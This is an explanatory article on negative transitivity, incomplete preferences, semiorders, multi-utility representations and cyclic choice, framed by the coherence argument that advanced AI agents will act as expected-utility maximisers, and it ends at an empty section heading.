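# Negative transitivity, incomplete preferences and coherence arguments for AI agents

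## What does negative transitivity say, and why does utility theory need it?

Negative transitivity requires that if an agent prefers some option x to another option z, then for any third option y, the agent prefers x to y or y to z. Utility theory needs this condition because it represents preferences by numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options, and only a ranking, possibly with ties, fits on a numerical scale. An agent has such a ranking if its preferences satisfy negative transitivity and it never prefers x to y and y to x at once.

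Some researchers predict that advanced AI systems will avoid courses of action that are certain to leave them worse off, and will therefore behave as though they maximise the expected value of a single utility function. No such function exists for an agent whose preferences violate negative transitivity, so the prediction holds only if advanced AI systems satisfy that condition.

### Preference as a relation between two options

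A preference always compares two things. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone who says he prefers to ride his motorcycle, which has no clear meaning until he adds what he prefers it to. Economists therefore treat preference as a binary relation, which either holds or fails to hold for each ordered pair of options. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, does not define this relation in terms of anything else. He assumes only that people can identify at least some of their preferences by questioning themselves.

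The notation x ≻ y means that the agent prefers x to y (strict preference), and x ≽ y means that the agent likes x at least as much as y (weak preference). The agent is indifferent between x and y if it likes each at least as much as the other, and has a preferential gap between them if it likes neither at least as much as the other.

Indifference and gaps are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference. Border imagines choosing between a holiday in Cork, Ireland, and one in Ayr, Scotland. He might have no feeling that relates the two, and he insists that this differs from indifference, which is itself a felt relation between them. A third option shows the difference. Let Cork+ be the same Cork holiday with a €20 dinner voucher, and suppose two travellers, Ian and Nora, both prefer Cork+ to Cork. Ian is indifferent between Cork and Ayr, so the voucher is enough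 to make him prefer Cork+ to Ayr. Nora has a preferential gap between Cork and Ayr. The two places attract her for such different reasons that, even with the voucher, she has no preference between Cork+ and Ayr.

Cork+ is a sweetening of Cork, meaning a version that is slightly better in one respect and otherwise the same. A souring, such as Cork with a €20 surcharge, is slightly worse in one respect. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses sourings to make the distinction between indifference and a preferential gap matter in practice. He observes that relabelling every indifference in an ordinary set of preferences as a gap would make the agent no easier to exploit and would change nothing in practice. He therefore stipulates that a preferential gap must remain after at least some souring of one of the two options. If every souring creates a preference, he treats the agent as indifferent.

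Asymmetry is the rule that if x ≻ y, then not y ≻ x. Transitivity is the rule that if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z, and there is a matching rule for weak preference. Completeness concerns weak preference: for every pair of options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an equivalent version, on which the agent prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent, and its entry includes the remark that in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them. Negative transitivity is the following condition on strict preference:

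If x ≻ z, then for every option y, x ≻ y or y ≻ z.

"Is taller than" and "is an ancestor of" are both asymmetric and transitive, but only the first satisfies negative transitivity. If Ann is taller than Carl, then anyone else is shorter than Ann or taller than Carl, because heights lie along one line. But Ann can be Carl's ancestor while Bea, who comes from an unrelated family, is neither Ann's descendant nor Carl's ancestor. Ian's preferences are structured like heights, and Nora's like ancestry. She prefers Cork+ to Cork, but she neither prefers Cork+ to Ayr nor prefers Ayr to Cork.

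The name comes from the contrapositive of the condition. If the agent does not prefer x to y, and does not prefer y to z, then it does not prefer x to z. In other words, the negation of strict preference is transitive.

### Two consequences

David Kreps's textbook *Notes on the Theory of Choice* (1988) builds the theory of preference on asymmetry and negative transitivity, and Davies (2007), in *Decision Behavior*, follows Kreps's development. Both properties go into the definition of a strict preference relation. Ordinary transitivity does not, because one can prove it:

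1. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z.
2. Apply negative transitivity to x ≻ y, with z as the third option. Either x ≻ z or z ≻ y.
3. Asymmetry excludes z ≻ y, because y ≻ z.
4. So x ≻ z.

The reverse does not hold. Nora has exactly one strict preference, for Cork+ over Cork. Her preferences are asymmetric, and they are transitive because a chain needs at least two preferences. They still violate negative transitivity, which is therefore the stronger condition.

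A second proof concerns cases where the agent has no strict preference between two options. The notation x ≈ y means that the agent prefers neither x to y nor y to x, whatever the reason.

1. Suppose x ≈ y and y ≈ z.
2. The agent does not prefer x to y, and does not prefer y to z. By the negated form of the condition, the agent does not prefer x to z.
3. Run the same step in the other direction. The agent does not prefer z to y, and does not prefer y to x, and so does not prefer z to x.
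4. So x ≈ z.

Negative transitivity therefore makes the absence of preference transitive, which sorts the options into tiers, with no preferences inside a tier and a strict order between tiers. If strict preferences are asymmetric and transitive, the converse also holds, so they satisfy negative transitivity exactly when the absence of preference is transitive (*Internal structure and analytical representation of preference relations*, 2023). Nora has no preference between Cork and Ayr, and none between Ayr and Cork+. Negative transitivity would require her to have none between Cork and Cork+ either, which would mean not caring about the €20 difference.

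Fishburn acknowledged the difficulty on the same page where he introduced the axiom. He called asymmetry an "obvious" condition and transitivity a reasonable one, but wrote that people would need a "rather uncanny power of preferential judgment" to satisfy the full condition. He gave a funding example in which it fails.

### Building a utility function by counting

Why would anyone assume something so demanding? The answer is that numbers have this structure, so any preferences that numbers represent must have it too. A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that

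x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y).

On a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when strict preference is asymmetric and negatively transitive.

Suppose the function exists. If u(x) > u(y), then u(y) is not greater than u(x), so ≻ is asymmetric. For negative transitivity, let u(x) > u(z) and take any y. If u(y) < u(x), then x ≻ y. Otherwise, u(y) ≥ u(x) > u(z), so y ≻ z.

For the other direction, suppose that the two axioms hold. Say that x beats w when the agent prefers x to w, and let u(x) be the number of options that x beats. We need to check two things.

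If x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y). By transitivity, x beats everything that y beats. It also beats y itself, which y cannot do because ≻ is asymmetric. So x beats at least one more option than y does.

If the agent does not prefer x to y, then u(x) is no greater than u(y). For any w that x beats, negative transitivity implies that x beats y or y beats w. The agent does not prefer x to y, so y beats w. This means y beats everything that x beats, so its count is at least as high.

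For Ian, Cork+ beats both Cork and Ayr, so the counts are 2 for Cork+ and 0 for the other two, which matches his preferences. For Nora, Cork+ beats only Cork, so the counts are 1 for Cork+ and 0 for the other two, which wrongly places Cork+ above Ayr. No other numbers would match her preferences either. She has no preference between Ayr and Cork, or between Ayr and Cork+, so u(Ayr) must equal both u(Cork) and u(Cork+). But she prefers Cork+ to Cork, so u(Cork+) must be higher than u(Cork).

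The first of the two checks used only asymmetry and transitivity, so even with Nora's counts, whenever she prefers x to y, x has the higher number. But x can also have the higher number without her preferring it to y, because ruling that out requires negative transitivity. Fishburn proves both results for countable sets, whose members can be put in a finite or endless list, though he leaves the finite case to the reader. His construction goes through the tiers in the order of the list and gives each new tier a rational number that fits its rank among the tiers already numbered. On larger sets the two axioms are still necessary but no longer sufficient. For example, lexicographic preferences, which rank options on one dimension and use a second only to break ties, can satisfy both axioms and still have no utility function.

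These utilities carry order and nothing more. Ian's 2, 0 and 0 could as well be 100, 7 and 7.

### Where completeness comes in

The word "completeness" has not appeared in either proof. Whether the axioms assume it anyway depends on which relation one takes as basic.

Fishburn and Kreps start from strict preference and define indifference as its absence. Fishburn did so partly for technical reasons and partly because people think in terms of preferring things. He acknowledged that this definition covers an agent who sees no real difference in value between x and y, one who is unsure which is better, and one who finds the two incomparable. By this definition, Nora and Ian are both indifferent between Cork and Ayr.

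Weak preference is then defined in terms of strict preference, with x ≽ y meaning that the agent does not prefer y to x. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) sets out this translation, as does Border, who cites Kreps for it. Under this definition, strict preference satisfies asymmetry and negative transitivity exactly when weak preference satisfies completeness and transitivity. Completeness follows from asymmetry, because the agent cannot prefer both x to y and y to x. If it does not prefer y to x, then x ≽ y by definition, and if it does not prefer x to y, then y ≽ x.

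That definition is harmless on its own. It only applies the word "indifferent" to Nora's gap, and she could accept the word. Negative transitivity then requires everything under that label to behave as true indifference does, so that sweetening either option at all makes it preferred to the other. An author who adopts both the definition and the axiom has ruled out preferential gaps without ever stating that agents can compare all their options.

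Suppose instead that weak preference is basic. Then x is strictly preferred to y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. There is indifference when x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold, and a gap when neither holds. Strict preference is now asymmetric by definition. Completeness is a separate axiom, and one can reject it while keeping weak preference transitive. Nora's weak preferences, for example, are transitive but incomplete. She likes Cork+ at least as much as Cork, likes each option at least as much as itself, and makes no other comparison.

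If we take weak preference as basic and assume it is transitive, we can also work out exactly when negative transitivity fails. Suppose that the agent prefers x to z, but doesn't prefer x to y or y to z. It can't be indifferent between x and y, because it would then prefer y to z. Nor can it be indifferent between y and z, because it would then prefer x to y. If it preferred y to x, transitivity would make it prefer y to z, and if it preferred z to y, transitivity would make it prefer x to y. So there must be a preferential gap between x and y, and another between y and z. Conversely, suppose that there is a gap between x and y that survives some souring of x. The agent prefers x to its soured version but has no preference between y and either of them, which violates negative transitivity. (If the gap survives a souring of y instead, the same argument works with x and y exchanged.) So an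 agent with transitive weak preferences violates negative transitivity only if it has preferential gaps. Without transitive weak preferences, an agent can violate it even if its preferences are complete, because its indifference may be intransitive. Border thinks the limits of our senses may make indifference intransitive.

Economists often treat the two pairs of axioms as interchangeable, but Rechenauer (2008), in *On the non-equivalence of weak and strict preference*, pointed out that the proof that they are equivalent relies on a definition that already implies completeness. With a weaker link between strict and weak preference, the equivalence fails, and he took this as a reason to regard weak preference as more fundamental.

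His conclusion does not follow from the failure of negative transitivity alone, because strict preferences involving third options can recover much of the lost distinction between indifference and non-comparability. Fishburn himself defined a narrower relation that holds between x and y when, for every option z, the agent lacks a preference between x and z if and only if the agent lacks one between y and z. He proved that this relation is transitive even when negative transitivity fails. It holds between Cork and Ayr for Ian but not for Nora, because she prefers Cork+ to Cork but not to Ayr. *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences* (Karni, 2011) examines a later definition of weak preference that also separates indifference from non-comparability, and that agrees with the customary one whenever preferences are complete. So the mistake is more in calling every absence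 of preference indifference than in starting from strict preference.

Another way to get completeness is to define preferences in terms of choices. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* includes a definition on which x ≽ y means that the agent might choose x from the pair. This relation is complete because the agent always chooses something, but it need not be transitive, and the strict preferences it yields need further axioms to satisfy negative transitivity. Nora might take either holiday when choosing between Cork and Ayr, and either when choosing between Cork+ and Ayr, but she would never take Cork over Cork+. Because she has to choose, her preference gap appears as a failure of transitivity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies the same objection to the data that developers use to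 align AI systems with human values, because the people who compare the alternatives must generally state a preference and cannot answer that the two are incomparable.

### Preferences over lotteries

So far the options have been certain. The best-known theorem in the field, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, covers risky options as well. Call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, and let pX + (1−p)Z be the compound lottery that yields lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

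- Completeness: for all lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for every lottery Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same thing into both sides does not disturb a preference.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. No outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

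For lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ P(o in X)·u(o) ≥ Σ P(o in Y)·u(o),

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes o. An agent like this is an expected-utility maximiser. The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates anything, only that its preferences match the probability-weighted average of one utility function. In versions that start from strict preference, asymmetry and negative transitivity take the place of the first two axioms.

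The utilities now represent more than the order of preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Cork+ to Ayr and Ayr to Cork. We can set u(Cork+) to 1 and u(Cork) to 0, and offer the traveller a choice between a guaranteed trip to Ayr and a lottery between Cork+ and Cork. If the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cork+ is 0.3, then u(Ayr) is 0.3.

This method cannot measure Nora's utility for Ayr, even if she accepts transitivity and independence. By independence, every lottery between Cork+ and Cork is worse than Cork+ and better than Cork. If she preferred Ayr to one of these lotteries, or were indifferent between them, then by transitivity she would prefer Ayr to Cork. If she preferred the lottery to Ayr, she would prefer Cork+ to Ayr. She has neither preference, so she has a gap between Ayr and every one of these lotteries, and no probability makes her indifferent between the lottery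 and Ayr.

Robert Aumann, one of the first to develop expected-utility theory without completeness, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms, as quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026). A theorem in that paper shows that, without completeness, a family of utility functions can represent the agent's preferences under suitable conditions, though the family is in general uncountably large. In the simplest version, the agent prefers one option to another when every function in the family ranks it higher. Two functions are enough for Nora's three holidays. Both rank Cork+ above Cork, but one ranks Ayr above both Cork options and the other ranks it below both.

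## When is it reasonable to lack a preference that negative transitivity demands?

There are two different reasons why an agent can lack a preference that negative transitivity demands. Some options differ by less than the agent can detect. Others, like Nora's holidays, differ so much in kind that a small advantage does not settle which is better.

### Differences too small to notice

*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) addresses the complaint that utility theory requires people to tell apart any two levels of utility, however close, which they cannot do. In Luce's example, quoted in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010), a man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before,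 so the last contains five cubes. He can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, and has no preference between them.

These preferences violate negative transitivity. He prefers cup 0 to cup 400, so negative transitivity requires him to prefer cup 0 to cup 1 or cup 1 to cup 400. He does not prefer cup 0 to cup 1, so he must prefer cup 1 to cup 400. The same reasoning with cup 2 as the third option shows that he must prefer cup 2 to cup 400. Repeating this for each cup in turn shows that he must prefer cup 399 to cup 400, but he doesn't, because those two taste the same to him.

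The just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference that a person can detect. Under Weber's law, from 1834, it is proportional to the strength of the stimulus, so the sweeter a coffee already is, the more sugar it takes to make a noticeable change. As *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out, indifference can't be transitive if just-noticeable differences are greater than zero. The standard model of choice is then an idealisation that sets them to zero.

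Luce's alternative was the semiorder, which builds a threshold into the theory. In its simplest form there is a utility function u and a positive number δ such that

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Let the utility of each cup be minus its number, and let δ be 50, so that the man notices a difference of more than half a cube. He prefers cup 0 to cup 60. But he has no preference between cup 0 and cup 30, or between cup 30 and cup 60, so negative transitivity fails. Strict preference is still transitive. If x is more than δ above y in utility, and y is more than δ above z, then x is more than 2δ above z, so he prefers x to z.

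Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, on a finite set of options, a function and threshold of this kind exist exactly when strict preference meets three conditions, which Suzuki sets out:

- Irreflexivity: no option is preferred to itself.
- Intervality: if w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- Semitransitivity: if w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then for every option z, w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

Semitransitivity is a weaker form of negative transitivity. Under negative transitivity, if w ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y for any third option z. Semitransitivity requires this only when w is at least two noticeable steps above y, so that w ≻ x and x ≻ y for some x. If a noticeable step is a difference of more than δ, then w is more than 2δ above y, and no third option can be within δ of both.

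Cups 0 and 30 taste the same to the coffee drinker side by side, but he prefers cup 0 to cup 60 and does not prefer cup 30 to cup 60. From this he can work out that cup 0 has less sugar than cup 30, though he could find out faster with a kitchen scale. If he cares about the amount of sugar, he now has grounds for a preference and can repair the violation. If he cares only about the taste, he still has no reason to prefer either cup. So limited discrimination shows that negative transitivity is false as a description of people, but it's a weaker objection to the condition as a standard for agents that can measure what they care about. With better instruments, these agents can detect smaller differences, which makes the condition a more accurate idealisation.

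### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She has no preference between them, and better instruments would not give her one, because she already sees clearly how they differ. If a dollar is added to the egg, she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but still has no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album.

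This is the same sweetening test as the dinner voucher in the case of Ian and Nora. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the option that came with it.

Philosophers call the reasoning behind the test the small-improvement argument. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with the dollar, and B the album.

1. She prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
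4. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A+ to B, because she prefers A+ to A and weak preference is transitive.
5. By 3 and 4, she is not indifferent between A and B.
6. By 1 and 5, she has a preferential gap between them, and her preferences are incomplete.

The small-improvement argument comes from Ronald de Sousa's 1974 paper "The Good and the True", though Leonard Savage had made a similar remark in 1954. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) quotes de Sousa's case of a woman who has no preference between her virtue and $1,000. The axioms imply that she must prefer $1,500 to her virtue, "yet she does not". Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang later applied the argument to value as well as preference. Raz compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Chang imagined a legal career and a philosophical one, neither better than the other,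 and added $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. It does not seem to follow that the legal career is now better.

The woman's preferences among A+, B and A follow the same pattern as the coffee drinker's among cups 0, 30 and 60. The two cases differ once we add a fourth option, B+, which is the album with a dollar. She prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A+ and B or between B+ and A. This breaks intervality, so no utility function with a threshold can represent her preferences. Adding more money to the egg breaks semitransitivity too. If the coffee drinker has no preference between two cups, two noticeable improvements in a row to one of them always create a preference for it. The woman notices every dollar added to the egg, but even a hundred of them might not make her prefer it to the album.

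### Which axiom has to go?

Step 4 of the argument assumes that weak preference is transitive. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* shows that the same judgements can be used against transitivity instead. If we keep steps 1 to 3 and assume completeness, the woman must be indifferent between A and B, because she prefers neither. But she prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A+ to B, so her weak preferences are not transitive. The three judgements are incompatible with having both axioms, but we need an independent reason to trust transitivity more before we give up completeness. The literature contains arguments on both sides, and the paper weakly favours transitivity.

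The sweetening test has the same limitation. The coffee drinker might like cups 0 and 30 equally well. Cup 60 is a souring of cup 0 that he can taste, yet he also has no preference between cup 60 and cup 30, so the test would wrongly count his indifference as a gap. The test therefore distinguishes indifference from a gap only in an agent whose weak preferences are transitive.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out how much transitivity the argument needs. The version that improves an option needs only the principle that if x ≻ y, and the agent is indifferent between y and z, then x ≻ z. The version that makes an option worse needs the principle that if the agent is indifferent between x and y, and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. Another version involves no improvement. A music lover has no preference between a performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and the first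 of two Bob Dylan concerts, and is indifferent between the two concerts, but prefers the second concert to the opera. To conclude that she has a preferential gap between the opera and the first concert, one must assume that indifference is transitive.

Van Hees and colleagues also show that a weaker assumption, Suzumura consistency, is enough if the aim is only to establish a gap somewhere among the three options. Suzumura consistency forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. If the woman with the egg has no gaps, she has such a cycle, because she is indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, but prefers A+ to A. Someone who wants to keep completeness must therefore accept this cycle and the possibility that a trader could exploit it. But the cycle contains only one strict preference, so it does not stop her from choosing well in a single decision, since A+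 and B are each at least as good as the other two options. For this reason, they deny that the argument proves the existence of gaps.

Steps 1 to 3 are enough to violate negative transitivity, whether we describe the woman as having a gap or intransitive indifference. She prefers A+ to A, but she neither prefers A+ to B nor prefers B to A. Messerli and Reuter (2016) point out in *Hard cases of comparison* that the form of transitivity these cases violate is logically equivalent to negative transitivity. To keep the condition, one has to reject at least one of the three judgements.

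Gustafsson and Espinoza attacked the judgements in 2010. Gustafsson's thesis, *Essays on value, preference and freedom*, summarises the objection: there may be reasons to believe each premise of the argument, but these reasons conflict, so they give us no reason to believe all the premises together. In the egg example, perhaps no one has good reason both to take dollars so seriously that a single dollar creates a preference for A+ over A and to treat a dollar as negligible in the choice between A+ and B.

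Erik Carlson replies in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that changing one of the premises removes the conflict. The examples also suggest another answer. The dollar is the only difference between A+ and A, so it can decide that choice however little it matters. A+ and B differ in many other ways, so someone can give a dollar the same small importance in both choices and find that it settles only the first. De Sousa's extra $500 and Chang's extra $1,000 make the point more clearly, because those sums are not negligible.

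People do make all three judgements. Messerli and Reuter gave participants easy and hard comparisons, and found that a significant majority violated transitivity in the hard ones. A later paper, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (Reuter and Messerli 2017), found that most people violate transitivity only when the choice is also important. These results make it difficult to dismiss the cases as a philosopher's invention, though the people who make these judgements may still be mistaken.

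### What is missing when a preference is missing?

Raz took the argument to show that the options are incomparable, meaning that no positive value relation holds between them. Chang replied that a fourth relation, which she calls parity, can hold in addition to better, worse and equally good. Two careers are on a par if there is a real difference in value between them that favours neither. Derek Parfit and James Griffin instead called such options roughly equal, meaning that they can be compared, but only imprecisely. Negative transitivity is false on all these views, which differ in how they describe its failure.

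Messerli and Reuter tried to settle part of this dispute by experiment. Suppose that two extra holidays persuade Steve to choose law over art, and that Sandra needs six. If the careers are strictly incomparable, they reasoned, anyone who accepts such an offer does so for the holidays, so the people who value holidays most should need the fewest. If the careers are roughly comparable, the number should depend much more on how rough the comparison is. Their results did not fit strict incomparability in some of the hard cases, and they concluded that parity or rough equality gives a better interpretation. But rough comparability also predicts some of the correlation between valuing holidays more and needing fewer, so the test separates the two views less cleanly than their reasoning suggests. If law has to improve by some fixed amount before a person chooses it, someone who values each holiday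 twice as much needs half as many.

John Broome argues, more conservatively, that it is vague which career is better. His argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle: if we can deny that y is better than x, but can't deny that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Consider a series of legal careers ordered by salary, from one so badly paid that philosophy is clearly better to one so well paid that law is clearly better. Suppose that, for a stretch in the middle, it is false that either is better. The top of that stretch is surely blurred, so there should be a legal career there for which we can deny that philosophy is better, but can't quite deny that law is. By the collapsing principle, law is then better, so the career is not a borderline case. The stretch would therefore have a sharp edge, which is hard to believe, so Broome concludes that the middle contains vagueness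 and no incomparability.

The principle has counterexamples. In one, baldness makes a man a worse cavalier, and two cavaliers are alike except that the first definitely isn't bald and the second is a borderline case. We can deny that the second is better, but we can't deny that the first is. The principle therefore implies that the first is definitely better, even though it is vague whether they differ in the only way that matters.

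If the woman's preferences are vague, negative transitivity can still hold in a sense. Suppose that every acceptable way of making her preferences precise gives a complete ranking. She prefers A+ to B or B to A on each ranking, so the statement "A+ ≻ B or B ≻ A" is true on all of them, although neither half is. If ≻ means "definitely prefers", however, her preferences still violate negative transitivity. Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument can't distinguish strict incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Chang thinks our experience of hard choices is evidence against vagueness. Most of the people Reuter and Messerli studied accepted a random procedure for settling a hard choice, though philosophers commonly hold that this would be wrong.

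Donald Regan went further and denied that a fully rational person would make the three judgements. In his view, she should conclude only that she is uncertain which option is better. Negative transitivity would then hold for her real preferences, but she would not fully know what they are.

Ignorance does not explain her choices very well, however. If she can assign probabilities to the possible values of the egg and the album, and she goes by expected value, she will prefer one of them unless their expected values are exactly equal, in which case adding a dollar to either one will make her prefer it. She will have a preferential gap only if her uncertainty is too deep to be represented by a single set of probabilities, or if she does not go by expected value.

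Evidence also suggests that people sometimes have no preference to discover. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment about two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean the beach completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partly for $250,000. When psychologists asked 104 people to choose, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. A settled preference should not depend so heavily on how someone asks about it. Cailloux and Destercke count such reversals as evidence of incompleteness, but they define preference as an attraction that stays the same when irrelevant details change. On a looser definition, the same results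 show complete preferences that vary with the question.

### Several utility functions in place of one

A utility function with a threshold can represent the coffee drinker's preferences, but not those of the woman with the egg. One way to represent hers in part is with a single utility function of the kind in Robert Aumann's 1962 paper "Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom". As with the counts for Nora's holidays, a preferred option always has the higher expected utility, but an option with higher expected utility is not always preferred. The function therefore does not show which pairs of options she has no preference between.

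In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok recovered the missing information by using a set of functions. If weak preference is transitive and satisfies independence and a suitable continuity condition, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for lotteries X and Y,

X ≽ Y if and only if, for every u in U, the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y.

An agent strictly prefers X to Y when every utility function gives X at least as high a value as Y and at least one gives X a higher value. If one function favours X and another favours Y, the agent has a preferential gap between them.

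Suppose two functions represent the woman's preferences. Both assign one unit to each dollar, but u₁ gives more weight to the egg and u₂ gives more weight to the album.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Egg and a dollar | 5,001 | 2,001 |
| Album | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| $3,400 in cash | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Coin toss between the egg and the album | 3,500 | 3,500 |

Both functions rank the egg with the dollar above the egg alone, so she prefers it. They disagree about the egg and the album, with or without the dollar, so she has a gap there and violates negative transitivity. The egg scores 3,000 units lower than the album on u₂, so she will prefer the egg only if it comes with at least $3,000. Her strict preferences are transitive, because if both functions rank A above B and B above C, they both rank A above C.

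In the example, she has a gap between the egg and $3,400, and another between the album and $3,400, so she prefers neither prize to the cash. But she prefers a coin toss between the two prizes to the cash, since both functions give the toss 3,500. No expected-utility maximiser could have this combination of attitudes. If a maximiser preferred neither prize to the cash, the average of the prizes' utilities could not exceed the utility of the cash, so the maximiser would not prefer the toss either.

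More than one set of utility functions can represent her preferences. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ as a third function would change none of them, because whenever the two agree, so does their average. A set of rankings can also replace a threshold if we only want to represent strict preferences over a finite list of options with certain outcomes. Three rankings are always enough for a finite semiorder, with x preferred to y exactly when all three put x higher. But a threshold can't represent all the preferences that a set of rankings can, as the four options with the egg and the album showed.

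The same set of functions can represent different values that the agent holds, different ways of making a vague preference precise, or different guesses about a preference that already exists. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start from such guesses. An analyst collects every model that fits what a person has said so far, and counts x as "necessarily preferred" to y only if all the models agree. Each new answer can rule out some models and close some gaps in the ranking. If the functions instead represent conflicting values, the gaps will remain even if the agent answers every question truthfully.

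## Can a rational agent's choices be intransitive?

The woman with the egg violates negative transitivity because she lacks a preference. An agent can also violate it while having a strict preference between every pair of options, for example by preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Since x ≻ y, negative transitivity requires x ≻ z or z ≻ y. Asymmetry rules out both, because z ≻ x and y ≻ z. These preferences form a cycle, so they also violate ordinary transitivity.

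Cyclic preferences are harder to defend than incomplete ones. If an agent's preferences among three options form a cycle, then whichever option it takes, it prefers another it could have had, and a trader might charge it for each swap around the cycle. Yet psychologists have reported people who choose in cycles, and some philosophers think this can be rational.

### Choosing by several criteria

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge options by many criteria will have circular preferences, which no utility function can represent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe May's experiment, in which he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

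| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

All 17 students whose choices formed a cycle chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If they had chosen at random, some would have cycled in the opposite direction. May thought these students picked whichever partner won on more criteria. A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. The other 45 students ranked the partners without a cycle, 21 of them in order of intelligence.

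In voting, this pattern is called the Condorcet paradox and has been known since the 18th century. A majority of voters can prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A, even though each voter has an ordinary ranking. This can happen even when the majorities are large. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that if someone always chooses an option that wins on at least 11 of 12 criteria, twelve options are enough to form a cycle. But a person choosing a partner can consider how much each advantage matters, which an election can't easily do and which someone who only counts wins ignores.

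May's students made one hypothetical choice for each pair. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) used five gambles to test whether the same person would repeatedly choose in a cycle when real money was at stake.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
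| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed each prize as a number but each chance as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to go by the prize when choosing between neighbours, and by the chance of winning when choosing between a and e. He called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. An employer follows one if she hires whichever of two applicants scores higher on an intelligence test, unless the scores are within three points of each other, in which case she hires the more experienced. Suppose three applicants score 115, 117 and 119, and have seven, three and zero years of experience. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

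Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. In five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their answers. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. By that measure, six of the eight had cyclic preferences. One chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another described his rule almost exactly as Tversky had predicted, and when the experimenter asked whether it might lead to intransitivity, he said he did not think so.

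Tversky also proved how easily such cycles arise. Suppose an agent takes the difference between x and y on each criterion, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results:

x ≻ y if and only if φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0.

Each uᵢ measures how good an option is on criterion i, and each φᵢ is an increasing function that determines how much a difference of a given size counts. With three or more criteria, transitivity holds only if every φᵢ is linear, so that a difference twice as large always counts twice as much. With two criteria, the functions can be curved as long as they have the same shape apart from a change of scale. So an agent can consider every criterion in every choice and still have cyclical preferences.

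### Variable choices or cyclical preferences?

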